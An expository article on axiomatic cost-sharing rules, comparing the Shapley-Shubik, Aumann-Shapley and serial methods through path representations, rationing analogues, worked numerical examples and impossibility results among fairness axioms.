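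The converse is easier to prove. If the shares are a weighted average over orders of delivery, they are additive because cost increases are additive, and a dummy pays nothing because their units never increase the cost.

Budget balance also prevents leaks in the flow in more general settings. *Flow methods for cooperative games with generalized coalition configuration* (2024) proves that a value giving each player a weighted sum of marginal contributions distributes exactly the total if and only if it is a flow method.

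The flow is unique for a given rule, but the weights on the orders may not be. Suppose two agents demand 2 units each. Averaging the orders 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 2, 1 gives the same shares as averaging 1, 2, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 1, 2, whatever the cost function. All four orders pass through $(1,1)$, and the two pairs use the same steps before and after it in different combinations.

If each agent demands a single unit, each path through the grid is an order of arrival. Moulin and Vohra point out that the theorem then yields the random order values, which Robert Weber characterised in 1988. A random order value averages each agent's added cost over the arrival orders, which can be weighted in any way. Shapley's formula is the case where all orders have equal weight.

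### What the dummy axiom removes

Moulin and Vohra's more general theorem shows what additivity implies on its own. It describes the extreme additive rules, those that are not averages of other additive rules. Each one raises the quantities along a chain of points and charges each increase in cost to a single agent. But a single step in the chain can raise several agents' demands at once, and the agent charged may be one whose demand did not rise.

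When the demands are 2 and 1, there are 16 of these extreme rules. One charges agent 2 the whole bill whatever the cost function is. Another rule, an average of the 16, charges in proportion to demands even when the goods are not homogeneous. It charges agent 1 two thirds of every increase in cost, regardless of who receives the unit.

Under the dummy axiom, if a cost depends only on one agent's demand, that agent must pay all of it, because everyone else is a dummy. An average of several rules can charge an agent the entire bill only if each of those rules does. So every extreme rule in the average must charge each increase in cost to the agent whose demand caused it. Only three of the 16 do this, and they are the three orders of delivery in the running example.

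### Three sets of weights

All three rules can now be written as weights on the same three orders.

| Order of delivery | Shares of the 27 | Shapley-Shubik | Aumann-Shapley | Serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 8, 19 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 20, 7 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 26, 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Resulting shares | | 17, 10 | 18, 9 | 23, 4 |

The Shapley-Shubik rule uses only the orders that complete one agent's demand before starting the other's. The serial rule gives each agent one unit, in either order, before agent 1 receives her second, so agent 2's unit never comes last.

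The equal weights of the Aumann-Shapley rule come from treating each unit as a separate player. Sprumont (2005), in *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method*, defines the price of each unit as its Shapley value in the resulting game. Three units can arrive in six orders. Since agent 1's two units are interchangeable, each row of the table accounts for two of these orders.

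Changing the weights gives other rules, which can charge agent 1 any amount from 8 to 26, the full range that the earlier calculation left open. The two axioms therefore do not narrow that range for this bill, but they do require the same weights to divide every other bill at these demands. With weights of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, for example, agent 2 pays 4 of the 27 and nothing towards a cost that arises only at the third unit. With weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, he pays half of that cost.

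### When demands can be any quantity

Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gives a direct proof of the corresponding theorem for goods that agents can order in any non-negative quantity. An order of delivery becomes a path $\gamma$, where $\gamma(t)$ is the list of quantities delivered by time $t$. The path runs from $\gamma(0) = 0$ to $\gamma(1) = x$, and no quantity ever falls along it. The theorem, which Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) restate in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, has these conditions:

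- The cost function has continuous partial derivatives, is zero at zero demand, and never falls when a demand rises.
- Cost shares are never negative.

Under these conditions, a rule satisfies budget balance, additivity and dummy if and only if there is a probability distribution $\mu_x$ over paths, which does not depend on the cost function, such that

$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \int \left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i}\bigl(\gamma(t)\bigr)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt\right] d\mu_x(\gamma).$$

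The inner integral is what agent $i$ pays along one path, and the outer integral averages these payments over paths. Friedman notes in the working paper *Paths in Additive Cost Sharing* that the average may involve infinitely many paths. The three familiar rules need only a few. For two agents, the Shapley-Shubik rule averages two paths, and the Aumann-Shapley and serial rules use one each.

Dividing the units more finely can change the Aumann-Shapley shares. The term $3x_1^2x_2$ of the expanded cube equals 12 at the actual demands. Averaging equally over the three orders of whole units splits this into shares of 7 and 5, while the straight line used for divisible goods gives 8 and 4. The two methods give the same shares for the complete cubic cost because it depends only on the total quantity.

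The smoothness condition guarantees a marginal cost to charge at every point of every path. Without the condition on negative shares, budget balance, additivity and dummy would also permit paths that turn back, as Lundstrom and colleagues explain. For example, a path could deliver agent 2's unit, deliver one unit to agent 1, take agent 2's unit back, deliver agent 1's second unit, and finally deliver agent 2's unit again. Suppose the only cost is a charge of 1 for producing more than one unit. Agent 1's first unit triggers the charge, taking back agent 2's unit cancels it, and agent 1's second unit triggers it again. Agent 1 pays 2 and agent 2 receives 1, although ordering more never lowers the cost. Both conditions matter when the theorem is later applied to neural networks, whose outputs can fall as an input rises.

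### Cost sharing as rationing

Additive rules for homogeneous goods can also be pictured in terms of rationing problems, where agents claim amounts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that add up to more than the available quantity $t$. The usual example is dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among its creditors. *Consistent cost sharing* (Koster, 2011) builds on a correspondence that Moulin and Shenker published in 1994. The correspondence covers additive rules that charge each agent exactly their own demand when every unit costs 1, and it matches each such rule with a rationing method under which no agent's ration falls when $t$ increases.

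Every path rule meets the condition on unit costs. If every unit costs 1, the total cost is $x_1 + \dots + x_n$. All agents except $i$ are dummies in the term $x_i$, so agent $i$ pays it.

The correspondence relies on an especially simple cost function, in which each of the first $t$ units costs 1 and all further units are free. The bill is then $t$, and dividing it among agents with demands $x$ is the same as rationing $t$ units among agents with those claims. Let $r_i(t)$ be agent $i$'s share of this bill, or equivalently their ration. Raising $t$ adds a cost for some further units, and since nobody's share of an added cost is negative, nobody's ration falls. Every smooth cost function of the total quantity can be assembled from costs of this kind, so the rations determine all the shares:

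$$\varphi_i(x,C) = \int_0^{x_1 + \dots + x_n} c'(t)\, dr_i(t).$$

Each agent pays for the units they would gain as the available quantity grew from zero to the total. For a path rule, $r_i(t)$ is the amount that agent $i$ has received, averaged over the paths, once $t$ units have been delivered.

Each of the three rules corresponds to a rationing method. The Aumann-Shapley rule corresponds to proportional rationing, which gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. The serial rule corresponds to uniform rationing, which gives everyone the same amount, or their full claim if that is smaller. The Shapley-Shubik rule corresponds to random priority, in which agents take turns in a random order and each receives their full claim or whatever is left. For claims of 2 and 1, the average rations are as follows.

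| Units available | Proportional | Uniform | Random priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 3/2, 1/2 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |

In the running example the three units cost 1, 7 and 19. Under uniform rationing, agent 1 gains half of the first unit, half of the second and all of the third, so she pays $0.5 + 3.5 + 19 = 23$. Under random priority, she gains half of the first unit, all of the second and half of the third, so she pays $0.5 + 7 + 9.5 = 17$. Under proportional rationing, she gains two thirds of each unit and pays $\frac{2}{3} \times 27 = 18$.

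In the rationing view, the serial rule corresponds to uniform rationing, which satisfies small claims early, so small users pay for the first units. The rule therefore favours small users when marginal cost rises, because the first units cost the least, but not when marginal cost falls.

It also lets economists carry properties from one problem to the other. A rationing method is consistent if, after one agent leaves with their ration, using the same method to divide what is left gives the other agents the same rations as before. Proportional and uniform rationing are consistent, but random priority is not. Suppose 2 units are available for claims of 1, 2 and 3. Random priority gives the agents 1/3, 5/6 and 5/6 on average. If the third agent leaves with 5/6, 7/6 units are left, and a new lottery between the other two gives them 1/2 and 2/3 on average.

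Moulin had asked whether cost sharing has a comparable property. This is hard to define because when an agent pays and leaves, it's unclear which units they have paid for, and so what cost function the others now face. Koster calls a rule consistent if at least one suitable way of removing the departing agent's units leaves the other shares unchanged. Under this definition, an additive rule that charges agents their own demands at a constant unit cost of 1 is consistent exactly when its rationing method is. For homogeneous goods, average-cost and serial sharing are therefore consistent, but the Shapley-Shubik rule is not.

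Average-cost sharing is the only rule in this class for which it never matters which units a departing agent takes. In Koster's example, the cost of $y$ units is $y^2$ and three agents demand 1, 2 and 3 units, so the bill is 36 and the average-cost shares are 6, 12 and 18. The second agent could leave with the third and fourth units or with the first and sixth, since each pair costs 12. Either way, the other two agents must pay 24 for the remaining four units, and average-cost sharing again charges them 6 and 18.

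## Which of the axioms can hold together?

Additivity and the dummy axiom allow every path rule, so two users who favour different paths can't settle their argument with those axioms alone. Four of the other axioms might help: scale invariance, demand monotonicity, the upper bound and the average-cost property. It would be convenient to impose all four and see which rule is left. But Friedman and Moulin proved that a rule with additivity and dummy can satisfy at most two of the four, and that only three pairs are possible:

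- Scale invariance and demand monotonicity leave the random-order rules. A random-order rule serves the agents one after another, each with their whole demand at once, and averages over the possible orders with fixed weights. Adding symmetry leaves only the Shapley-Shubik rule.
- Demand monotonicity and the upper bound leave only the serial rule.
- Scale invariance and the average-cost property leave only the Aumann-Shapley rule.

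Each of the four axioms is compatible only with its neighbours in this list: upper bound, demand monotonicity, scale invariance, average-cost property. Any three of them include two that aren't neighbours, so no three can hold together.

The table adds two rules for comparison. One always serves agent 1 first, and the other charges in proportion to demands whether or not the goods are homogeneous. All five rules are additive.

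| Rule | Dummy | Symmetry | Scale invariance | Demand monotonicity | Upper bound | Average-cost property | Shares of the 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 17, 10 |
| Serial | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 23, 4 |
| Aumann-Shapley | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | 18, 9 |
| Agent 1 always first | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | 8, 19 |
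| Always proportional | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 18, 9 |

### Where each rule succeeds and fails

The Shapley-Shubik rule depends only on the cost of serving whole demands. Those costs are the same whether demand is measured in kilos or tons, so the rule is scale invariant. It is also demand monotone. In each order of arrival, an agent pays the cost of serving everyone up to and including that agent, minus the cost of serving only the earlier arrivals. Demanding more can raise the first cost but doesn't affect the second.

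The Shapley-Shubik rule does not protect small users. In the running example, agent 2's cap is 8, but he pays 10 under this rule and 9 under the Aumann-Shapley rule. The cap is looser with three users, but both rules still exceed it when the demands are 1, 2 and 3. The smallest user's cap is then $3^3 = 27$, while the Aumann-Shapley rule charges 36 and the Shapley-Shubik rule charges 40.

The Aumann-Shapley rule is scale invariant because stretching one axis keeps a straight line straight. But it violates demand monotonicity. Suppose club 1 sends leaders to a dance class, club 2 sends followers, and the teacher charges 1 per couple, so the cost is $\min(z_1, z_2)$. With 2 leaders and 1 follower, the bill is 1. Leaders outnumber followers all along the straight line from zero to $(2,1)$, so an extra follower makes a new couple and an extra leader doesn't. Club 2 therefore pays the whole bill.

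Now suppose that club 2 sends 3 followers. There are 2 couples, so the bill is 2. Followers outnumber leaders all along the new line, so club 1 pays the whole bill and club 2 pays nothing. Club 2 has cut its share from 1 to 0 by sending two more people, one of whom has no partner. Under the Shapley-Shubik rule, its share would have risen from 1/2 to 1.

The drop is sudden because this cost function has a kink, but a smooth cost function can produce a drop too. Suppose the cost is $z_1z_2/(z_1+z_2)$, which is smooth everywhere except at zero, and agent 1 demands 2 units. Under the Aumann-Shapley rule, agent 2 pays 1/2 if he demands 2 units but only 3/8 if he demands 6, although the total cost rises from 1 to 1.5. Raising an agent's demand tilts the line towards his good, so he receives most of his units when the other agent has fewer. If his units cost less when the other agent has fewer,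 he can end up paying less for a larger order.

The serial rule avoids this. An agent who orders more stays in the process for longer, but nothing changes before the point where the agent would have stopped. The agent therefore pays the old share plus a nonnegative charge for the additional units. The upper bound holds for a similar reason. When agent $i$ stops, nobody has received more than $x_i$, so the facility has produced at most $nx_i$ units at a cost of at most $c(nx_i)$. Agent $i$ has paid part of that cost and pays nothing more.

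Demand monotonicity is harder to keep when each agent orders several goods at once. One extension of the serial rule to this setting scales down the quantities of all the goods an agent orders by the same proportion. Truchon and Téjédo (2002), in *Monotonicity and Bounds for Cost Shares under the Path Serial Rule*, report that this extension violates the axiom even when the goods are homogeneous.

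The serial rule fails scale invariance, and the failure can be large. If the facility in the running example measures good 1 in pairs, agent 1's demand becomes 1 and the cost function becomes $(2z_1 + z_2)^3$. The physical quantities and the bill of 27 are unchanged, but the two demands now rise together until they reach $(1,1)$. At time $t$ the marginal cost of good 1 is $6(3t)^2 = 54t^2$ and that of good 2 is $3(3t)^2 = 27t^2$. The shares are therefore 18 and 9, whereas in single units they were 23 and 4.

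Measuring good 1 in half-units moves the shares the other way. Agent 1's demand becomes 4, agent 2's good arrives earlier relative to agent 1's, and the shares are 24.75 and 2.25. Very large units for good 1 bring the shares close to 8 and 19, because agent 1 receives almost everything before agent 2 has received much. Very small units bring them close to 26 and 1. Whoever picks the units can therefore choose any division strictly between those extremes, which is essentially the whole range that additivity and dummy allow for this bill. Measuring both goods in the same unit removes the problem only when the goods are homogeneous.

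### How each compatible pair determines the shares

With two agents and divisible goods, it takes only a short argument to see why each of the three pairs allows so few rules. Each argument starts from the fact that an additive rule satisfying dummy averages over paths.

On its own, the average-cost property applies only to costs that depend on $z_1 + z_2$. Scale invariance extends it to costs that depend on any weighted sum, such as $(2z_1 + z_2)^3$. At demands of 2 and 1, this cost is 125. If we measure good 1 in half-units, agent 1's demand is 4 and the cost is the cube of total demand, which is 5. She therefore pays four fifths of 125, or 100.

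This is enough to divide the mixed terms in the original cube. Let $p$ be agent 1's share of $3z_1^2z_2$, which costs 12, and let $q$ be her share of $3z_1z_2^2$, which costs 6. She pays all 8 of $z_1^3$ and none of $z_2^3$. Under the original cost $(z_1+z_2)^3$ she pays 18, so

$$8 + p + q = 18.$$

Expanding $(2z_1+z_2)^3$ gives the same four terms, multiplied by 8, 4, 2 and 1. Additivity therefore requires

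$$64 + 4p + 2q = 100.$$

The only solution is $p = 8$ and $q = 2$, which are the Aumann-Shapley shares of those terms. The same argument with higher powers and other weights determines the shares for the remaining polynomials, and since polynomials can approximate any smooth cost function, it determines the shares for those functions too. An axiom about homogeneous goods therefore also determines the prices of goods that have nothing in common.

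Sun and Sundararajan credit this characterisation to Billera and Heath, to Mirman, and to Friedman and Moulin. The older versions used the consistency axiom, which implies the average-cost property.

**Scale invariance and demand monotonicity.** Changing the units of measurement doesn't change the fraction of each agent's demand that has been filled. Under scale invariance, the weights on the paths, described in these fractions, are therefore the same for all positive demands. Suppose a cost of 1 arises once agent 1 has at least $a$ units and agent 2 has at least 1 unit. Agent 2 pays it on paths where he receives his first full unit after agent 1 has reached $a$.

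Suppose that agent 2 raises his demand. His first unit is a smaller fraction of the new demand, so it arrives earlier on every path. On some paths it may now arrive before agent 1 reaches $a$, and on those agent 2 stops paying. His share therefore cannot rise, and demand monotonicity rules out a fall. So the set of paths on which agent 2 receives a given fraction of his demand after agent 1's $a$ units must be the same for every fraction, apart from paths with no weight. The same argument works with the agents exchanged. The only paths that satisfy both conditions deliver all of one agent's demand before any of the other's.

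The Aumann-Shapley line fails this test. If agent 1 demands 2 units and $a = 1$, she reaches $a$ halfway along the line. Agent 2 gets his first full unit at the end of the line if he demands 1, and a third of the way along if he demands 3. Raising his demand from 1 to 3 therefore lowers his share of the cost from 1 to 0, as happened with club 2.

Sun and Sundararajan's statement of the theorem includes a technical condition, continuity at zero, to rule out an exception that arises with three or more agents. The condition requires cost shares to change continuously as a demand approaches zero. Without it, a rule could serve agents 1, 2 and 3 in that order when all three have positive demands, but serve agent 2 before agent 1 when agent 3 demands nothing. This rule is scale invariant, because changing units never turns a zero demand into a positive one. It is also demand monotone, because an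 agent who demands nothing pays nothing and so can't pay less after demanding something. But it isn't a random-order rule, because its weights depend on who is taking part. Continuity at zero excludes it because agents 1 and 2 swap places as soon as agent 3 demands any positive amount, so their shares can jump.

Symmetry then determines the weights. If both agents demand 1 unit and a cost arises only when both receive their unit, symmetry requires them to split that cost equally, so each order must have a weight of one half. Scale invariance keeps the weights the same at all other positive demands. The other two pairs don't need symmetry as a separate axiom, because the serial and Aumann-Shapley rules are already symmetric.

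**Demand monotonicity and the upper bound.** Suppose agent 2 demands $r$ units, agent 1 demands more than $r$, the first $2r$ units are free, and each further unit costs 1. The upper bound caps agent 2's cost share at $c(2r) = 0$, so he can't receive any units after the facility has produced $2r$. Agent 1 therefore has at most $r$ units when agent 2 reaches $r$.

Suppose the cost is instead a charge of 1 that arises as soon as agent 2 has $r$ units or agent 1 has more than $r$. Agent 2 reaches $r$ first, so he pays all of it. If he raises his demand above $r$, demand monotonicity requires him to keep paying all of it, so he must still reach $r$ before agent 1 goes beyond it. The same is true for every $r$ below both demands, and with the agents' roles swapped. Neither agent can therefore get ahead of the other until one demand is complete, which is the serial rule.

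The upper bound alone protects an agent only when another agent demands more. When their demands are equal, the bound equals the total cost. Demand monotonicity extends this protection to equal demands, and the two agents' cost shares must then change together.

### Why the other three pairs fail

**Average-cost property and upper bound.** In the running example, agent 2's average-cost share of 9 exceeds his cap of 8, so no rule satisfies both axioms for all cost functions. This includes rules that violate additivity or dummy, because the proof uses neither axiom. In a more extreme case, the first two units are free and the third costs 1. The average-cost property then makes agent 2 pay a third of that cost, but his cap is zero.

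**Demand monotonicity and average-cost property.** Consider two cost functions:

$$A(z) = \min(z_1 + z_2,\, 1), \qquad B(z) = \max\bigl(\min(z_1, 1) + z_2 - 1,\ 0\bigr).$$

Under $A$, production costs 1 a unit up to a total of one unit and nothing after that. Under $B$, production is free up to a total of one unit, after which each further unit costs 1, except that agent 1's second unit never adds anything. Both functions are zero at zero demand and never fall as a demand rises. Their sum is

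$$A(z) + B(z) = \min(z_1, 1) + z_2.$$

To check this, suppose first that $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$. Then $A = z_1 + z_2$ and $B = 0$, and the sum is as stated because $z_1$ is at most 1. If $z_1 + z_2 > 1$, then $A = 1$. Since $\min(z_1,1) + z_2 - 1$ isn't negative, it equals $B$, and adding 1 gives the stated sum.

The sum is separable, meaning it is one cost depending only on agent 1's demand plus another depending only on agent 2's. Sun and Sundararajan prove as a lemma that additivity and dummy allow only one way to share such a cost. Each agent is a dummy in the other's part, so agent 1 pays $\min(x_1, 1)$ and agent 2 pays $x_2$.

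Function $A$ depends only on total quantity, so the average-cost property fixes its shares. By additivity, agent 1's share of $B$ is then her share of the sum minus her share of $A$.

| Demands | Agent 1's share of $A$ | Agent 1's share of $B$ | Agent 1's share of $A + B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Agent 1 ordered more, but her share of $B$ fell from 1/2 to 1/3, which violates demand monotonicity. If she still had to pay at least 1/2 of $B$, she would owe at least $2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6$ in total, but her share of the sum is exactly 1.

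Her second unit raises neither cost. Under the average-cost property she still pays more of $A$, because she has a larger share of the total quantity. She can't owe more across the two bills for a unit that adds no cost, so the extra charge on $A$ must be refunded on $B$. A user who saw only bill $B$ would have a reason to order the useless unit.

**Scale invariance and upper bound.** Take demands of 2 and 1 and the cost $\max(z_1 + z_2 - 2,\, 0)$, so that two units are free and the third costs 1. Agent 2's cap is zero and he pays nothing. Now measure good 1 in pairs. The demands become 1 and 1, and the cost function becomes

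$$G(z) = \max(2z_1 + z_2 - 2,\, 0).$$

Under scale invariance agent 2 still pays nothing. Compare $G$ with another cost function at the same demands,

$$F(z) = \max\bigl(z_1 + z_2 - \tfrac32,\, 0\bigr),$$

which gives a bill of 1/2. If $G - F$ is also a cost function, then $G$ is the sum of $F$ and $G - F$. By additivity agent 2's shares of those two pieces add up to zero, and since neither share is negative, he pays nothing towards $F$.

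It remains to check that $G - F$ never falls as either quantity rises from 0 to 1. Wherever $F$ is zero, the difference is just $G$, which never falls. Wherever $F$ is positive, $z_1 + z_2$ is above 3/2. Since $z_2$ is at most 1, $z_1$ must be above 1/2, and

$$2z_1 + z_2 - 2 = \bigl(z_1 + z_2 - \tfrac32\bigr) + \bigl(z_1 - \tfrac12\bigr) > 0.$$

So $G$ is positive there too, and $G - F = z_1 - \tfrac12$, which rises with $z_1$ and doesn't depend on $z_2$. Both functions are continuous, so nothing goes wrong where one region meets the other. Outside the range from 0 to 1 the difference can fall. If $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 3$, for example, $G = 1$ and $F = 3/2$. But Moulin and Vohra's independence of irrelevant costs means that an additive rule ignores quantities beyond the demands. (One could also hold $F$ constant once either quantity passes 1. The difference then never falls anywhere.)

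The argument also works with the agents exchanged. At demands of 1 and 2, the upper bound implies that agent 1 pays none of the cost $\max(z_1 + z_2 - 2, 0)$. Measuring good 2 in pairs changes the demands back to 1 and 1, and the cost to $\max(z_1 + 2z_2 - 2, 0)$. The same comparison with $F$ then shows that agent 1 pays nothing towards $F$, so neither agent does. But $F$ costs 1/2 at these demands, and budget balance requires the agents to pay the full cost.

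The upper bound favors the smaller user, but scale invariance makes it impossible to identify the smaller user. If a change of units makes both demands equal to 1, either agent could equally well have been the smaller user before the change.

A related result is the incompatibility between additivity and scale-invariant extensions of the serial rule, which Kolpin (1996) proved in *Multi-product serial cost sharing*.

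### How much the proofs assume

Several of these cost functions have kinks, whereas the representation by paths for divisible goods assumes smooth costs, but the rules still fail when the costs are smooth. In the proof about average-cost shares, a smooth curve $c(t)$ can replace $\min(t,1)$ if it stays close to it, flattens out in the same way and never rises faster than 1 per unit. The cost functions are then $c(z_1 + z_2)$ for $A$ and $c(z_1) + z_2 - c(z_1 + z_2)$ for $B$, and agent 1's share of $B$ still falls from about 1/2 to about 1/3 when she orders her second unit. The functions in the proof about scale invariance can also be smoothed, because that proof requires only that marginal costs never fall as the total rises.

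The form of the upper bound matters more. The version here caps agent $i$'s share at the full cost $c(nx_i)$. No additive rule with dummy can always meet the stricter cap of $c(nx_i)/n$, which might seem fairer because it is what each agent would pay if all $n$ demanded $x_i$ and split the bill equally. Suppose that the first three units cost 1 each and any further units are free. If agents 1 and 2 demand 2 and 1 units, agent 1's stricter cap is half the cost of four units, or 1.50. But for quantities $z_1$ and $z_2$ up to those demands, the cost is $z_1 + z_2$, so any additive rule with dummy, including the serial rule, must charge her 2, which is within the full cap of 3.

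The impossibility proofs need only a weaker form of the bound, which Moulin and Shenker call free lunch. It requires that an agent pay nothing when everyone could have that agent's demand for free. This is enough for the conflict with scale invariance, and also for the conflict with average-cost shares in the example where only the third unit costs anything. Raising the cap above $c(nx_i)$ therefore makes neither pair compatible, as long as the cap remains zero whenever $c(nx_i)$ is zero.

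Dropping the dummy axiom would make demand monotonicity and average-cost shares compatible. Charging in proportion to demands for all goods satisfies both. It is monotonic because an agent who orders more pays a larger fraction of a bill that hasn't fallen. But it violates dummy. At demands of 2 and 1, it charges agent 1 two thirds of $A + B$, or 4/3, when her own part of the cost is only 1. Dropping dummy would not resolve the conflict between scale invariance and the upper bound, because the proof of that conflict never uses it.

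Dropping additivity allows more rules, some of them unattractive. For example, a rule could charge average cost when the goods are homogeneous and use the Shapley-Shubik formula for every other cost function. It would satisfy dummy, demand monotonicity and the average-cost property. But if the cost depended even slightly on the mix of goods, not just the total, the rule would switch formulas, and in the running example agent 2's share would jump from 9 to about 10.

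A better candidate is Sprumont's extension of the serial rule that compares demands by their stand-alone costs. Truchon and Téjédo describe it for cost functions under which each agent's stand-alone cost rises with their demand. They report that Sprumont proved it is demand monotone when each agent orders a single good of their own, and that it satisfies a general form of scale invariance. When goods are homogeneous, it gives the original serial shares, so it also respects the upper bound. In the running example, agent 2's order costs 1 on its own, as does one unit of agent 1's good, whether the facility records that unit as one unit, half a pair or two half-units, so the shares are 23 and 4 in all three cases. Three of the four axioms hold together for these cost functions, but splitting the accounts into separate bills can change what each agent owes.

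## What other desirable properties conflict?

Friedman and Moulin's theorem assumes additivity and the dummy axiom. Other conflicts arise without additivity, and the simplest is about whether to accept the dummy axiom at all.

### Should equal demands cost the same?

The dummy axiom conflicts with the principle that equal demands should cost the same. Suppose the cost function is $3z_1 + z_2$ and each agent demands one unit, so the bill is 4. The shares are 3 and 1 if agents pay for the costs they cause, but 2 and 2 if equal demands cost the same. Shares of 2.50 and 1.50, halfway between these, satisfy neither principle.

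In Moulin and Vohra's example of rural and urban mail, these could be the costs of delivering one letter of each kind. Charging 2 per stamp would then cover both costs, and half the price of the urban stamp would go toward rural delivery.

Moulin and Sprumont's *Responsibility and Cross-Subsidization in Cost Sharing* (2002, published in a journal in 2006) works out what the theories of full and partial responsibility imply. Agents are responsible for their own demands under both theories, but they are also responsible for asymmetries in the cost function only under full responsibility.

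Full responsibility can make an agent pay more than another agent who orders more units. If agent 2 orders two units in the example and agent 1 still orders one, agent 2 pays 2 and agent 1 pays 3. Partial responsibility rules this out, but it makes agent 2 pay for a cost that only agent 1 can cause.

Each theory has its own version of the serial rule, and the subsidy-free version is the one used in the earlier sections. The cross-subsidizing version raises demands in the same way, but divides every increase in cost equally among the agents whose demands are still rising. If the cost is $3z_1 + z_2$ and the demands are 2 and 1, the total cost is 7. The subsidy-free version charges the agents 6 and 1, and the cross-subsidizing version charges them 5 and 2. In the running example the goods are homogeneous, so both versions charge 23 and 4.

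Moulin and Sprumont derive the two versions from distributivity, an axiom about production in two stages. Suppose the 27 in the running example is an amount of electricity, and $s$ units cost $s^2$, so the final bill is 729. One could divide the 729 directly, or first divide the 27 units and then use those amounts as the demands when dividing the 729. Distributivity requires both procedures to give the same shares. The serial rule satisfies the axiom, giving 697 and 32 either way. The Shapley-Shubik rule violates it, giving 396 and 333 directly but 459 and 270 in two stages.

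The subsidy-free version of serial sharing is essentially the only distributive rule that satisfies dummy and a ranking condition, under which an agent with a larger demand never pays less if the cost function is symmetric in the agents' demands. The cross-subsidizing version is the only distributive rule that satisfies separability and a stronger ranking condition, which applies to every cost function. Someone who favors serial sharing therefore still has to choose between the two principles.

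The choice also affects what one can require when demands change. In *On Demand Responsiveness in Additive Cost Sharing* (2005), Moulin and Sprumont study solidarity, an axiom requiring that when one agent demands more, the other agents' cost shares do not move in opposite directions. Under partial responsibility, this axiom characterises the quasi-proportional rules, which charge in proportion to rescaled demands. For example, if a rule squares the demands first, demands of 2 and 1 count as 4 and 1, and the shares of the 27 are 21.60 and 5.40.

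Solidarity in this general form is too strong under full responsibility. Suppose there are two bills of 1. The first arises only if agents 1 and 2 both take a service, and the second arises if agent 1 or agent 3 takes it. If only agents 2 and 3 take the service, agent 2 pays nothing and agent 3 pays 1. If agent 1 joins, Shapley's formula splits the first bill equally between agents 1 and 2 and the second equally between agents 1 and 3. Agent 2's payment rises to 1/2 because agent 1's arrival creates the first bill, while agent 3's falls to 1/2 because agent 1 now shares the second.

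Moulin and Sprumont therefore apply solidarity only to submodular costs. A cost function is submodular if the extra cost of serving an agent never rises when others demand more. This restricted axiom characterises the class they call fixed-flow methods, which includes the Shapley-Shubik and serial rules.

Most of these methods violate group monotonicity, the condition from Sprumont's axiomatisation of the serial rule that agents who raise their demands together do not all pay less. Suppose a cost of 1 arises once agent 3 has a unit and agents 1 and 2 have at least two units between them. If each agent demands one unit, the cost arises only when all three have been served, and the Shapley-Shubik rule charges each of them 1/3. If agents 1 and 2 each raise their demand to two, either of them can trigger the cost together with agent 3. The Shapley-Shubik shares become 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which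 halves the charge to agents 1 and 2. The serial rule still charges each agent 1/3, and *On Demand Responsiveness* identifies it as an exception among the fixed-flow methods. The quasi-proportional rules also satisfy group monotonicity, so partial responsibility has an advantage here.

A similar conflict arises in pricing water and electricity, where some households use more because they need more. Billette de Villemeur and Leroux (2016), in *Accounting for Needs when Sharing Costs*, look for rules that don't penalise households for greater needs but still hold them responsible for their consumption. They show that conventional tools such as monetary subsidies can't achieve this while balancing the budget. They arrive at two families of rules, one favouring compensation for needs and the other responsibility, and propose a compromise.

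### Equal or proportional division of a surplus

Even when the technology is symmetric, the surplus can be divided equally or proportionally. The two partners who work 2 hours and 1 hour produce 27 together, but would produce 8 and 1 working alone. Those amounts are their opportunity costs, which they give up by joining the partnership, and the remaining 18 is the surplus. Dividing it equally gives each partner 9, so they take home 17 and 10. Dividing it in proportion to opportunity costs gives them 16 and 2, so they take home 24 and 3.

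Moulin's book chapter *Equal versus proportional sharing* (2013) presents this as one of the simplest sharing problems with no obvious answer. It describes a parallel problem in which several people must split the cost of a bridge, given only that cost and how much each person benefits.

Moulin had characterised the two methods in 1987 with four axioms, which the Wikipedia article *Surplus sharing* lists:

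- Separability. The way a group of partners divides its part of the surplus depends only on the size of that part and on the opportunity costs of the group's members.
- No advantageous reallocation. A group can't increase its part of the surplus by shifting opportunity costs among its members.
- Additivity. Each partner's share grows in proportion to the surplus. (This concerns only the size of the surplus, so it is narrower than additivity in the cost function.)
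- Path independence. Dividing the surplus in two instalments gives the same result as dividing it all at once, provided that the first instalment counts towards the partners' opportunity costs when they divide the second.

Any three of the four axioms exclude every method except equal and proportional division, which both satisfy all four. Two methods therefore remain, so this isn't an impossibility theorem, but the axioms give no basis for choosing between them.

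The theorem requires at least three partners, because separability and no advantageous reallocation do not restrict how two partners divide a surplus. Any two of the axioms allow infinitely many methods between equal and proportional division, and each pair allows a different family. One such method, which averages the two divisions, satisfies additivity. It also gives no group a reason to shift opportunity costs among its members, because the group's share depends only on its size and total opportunity cost.

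But the average violates path independence. In the example, it gives the partners 12.50 and 5.50. If they first divide half of the surplus, they receive 6.25 and 2.75, which raises their opportunity costs to 14.25 and 3.75. These are proportionally closer than 8 and 1, so the second half is divided more equally, and the first partner receives about 12.06 in total instead of 12.50.

The average also violates separability. If a third partner has an opportunity cost of 9, the first two receive shares in the ratio 2 to 1. If the third partner's opportunity cost is zero, that ratio becomes 11 to 4, although nothing about the first two has changed.

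Dividing in proportion to the cube roots of opportunity costs solves the second problem. The shares in the example are 12 and 6, and the ratio between two partners' shares never depends on a third partner. But this rule lets a group gain by spreading its opportunity costs more evenly among its members, for instance by moving contributions from one member's name to another's.

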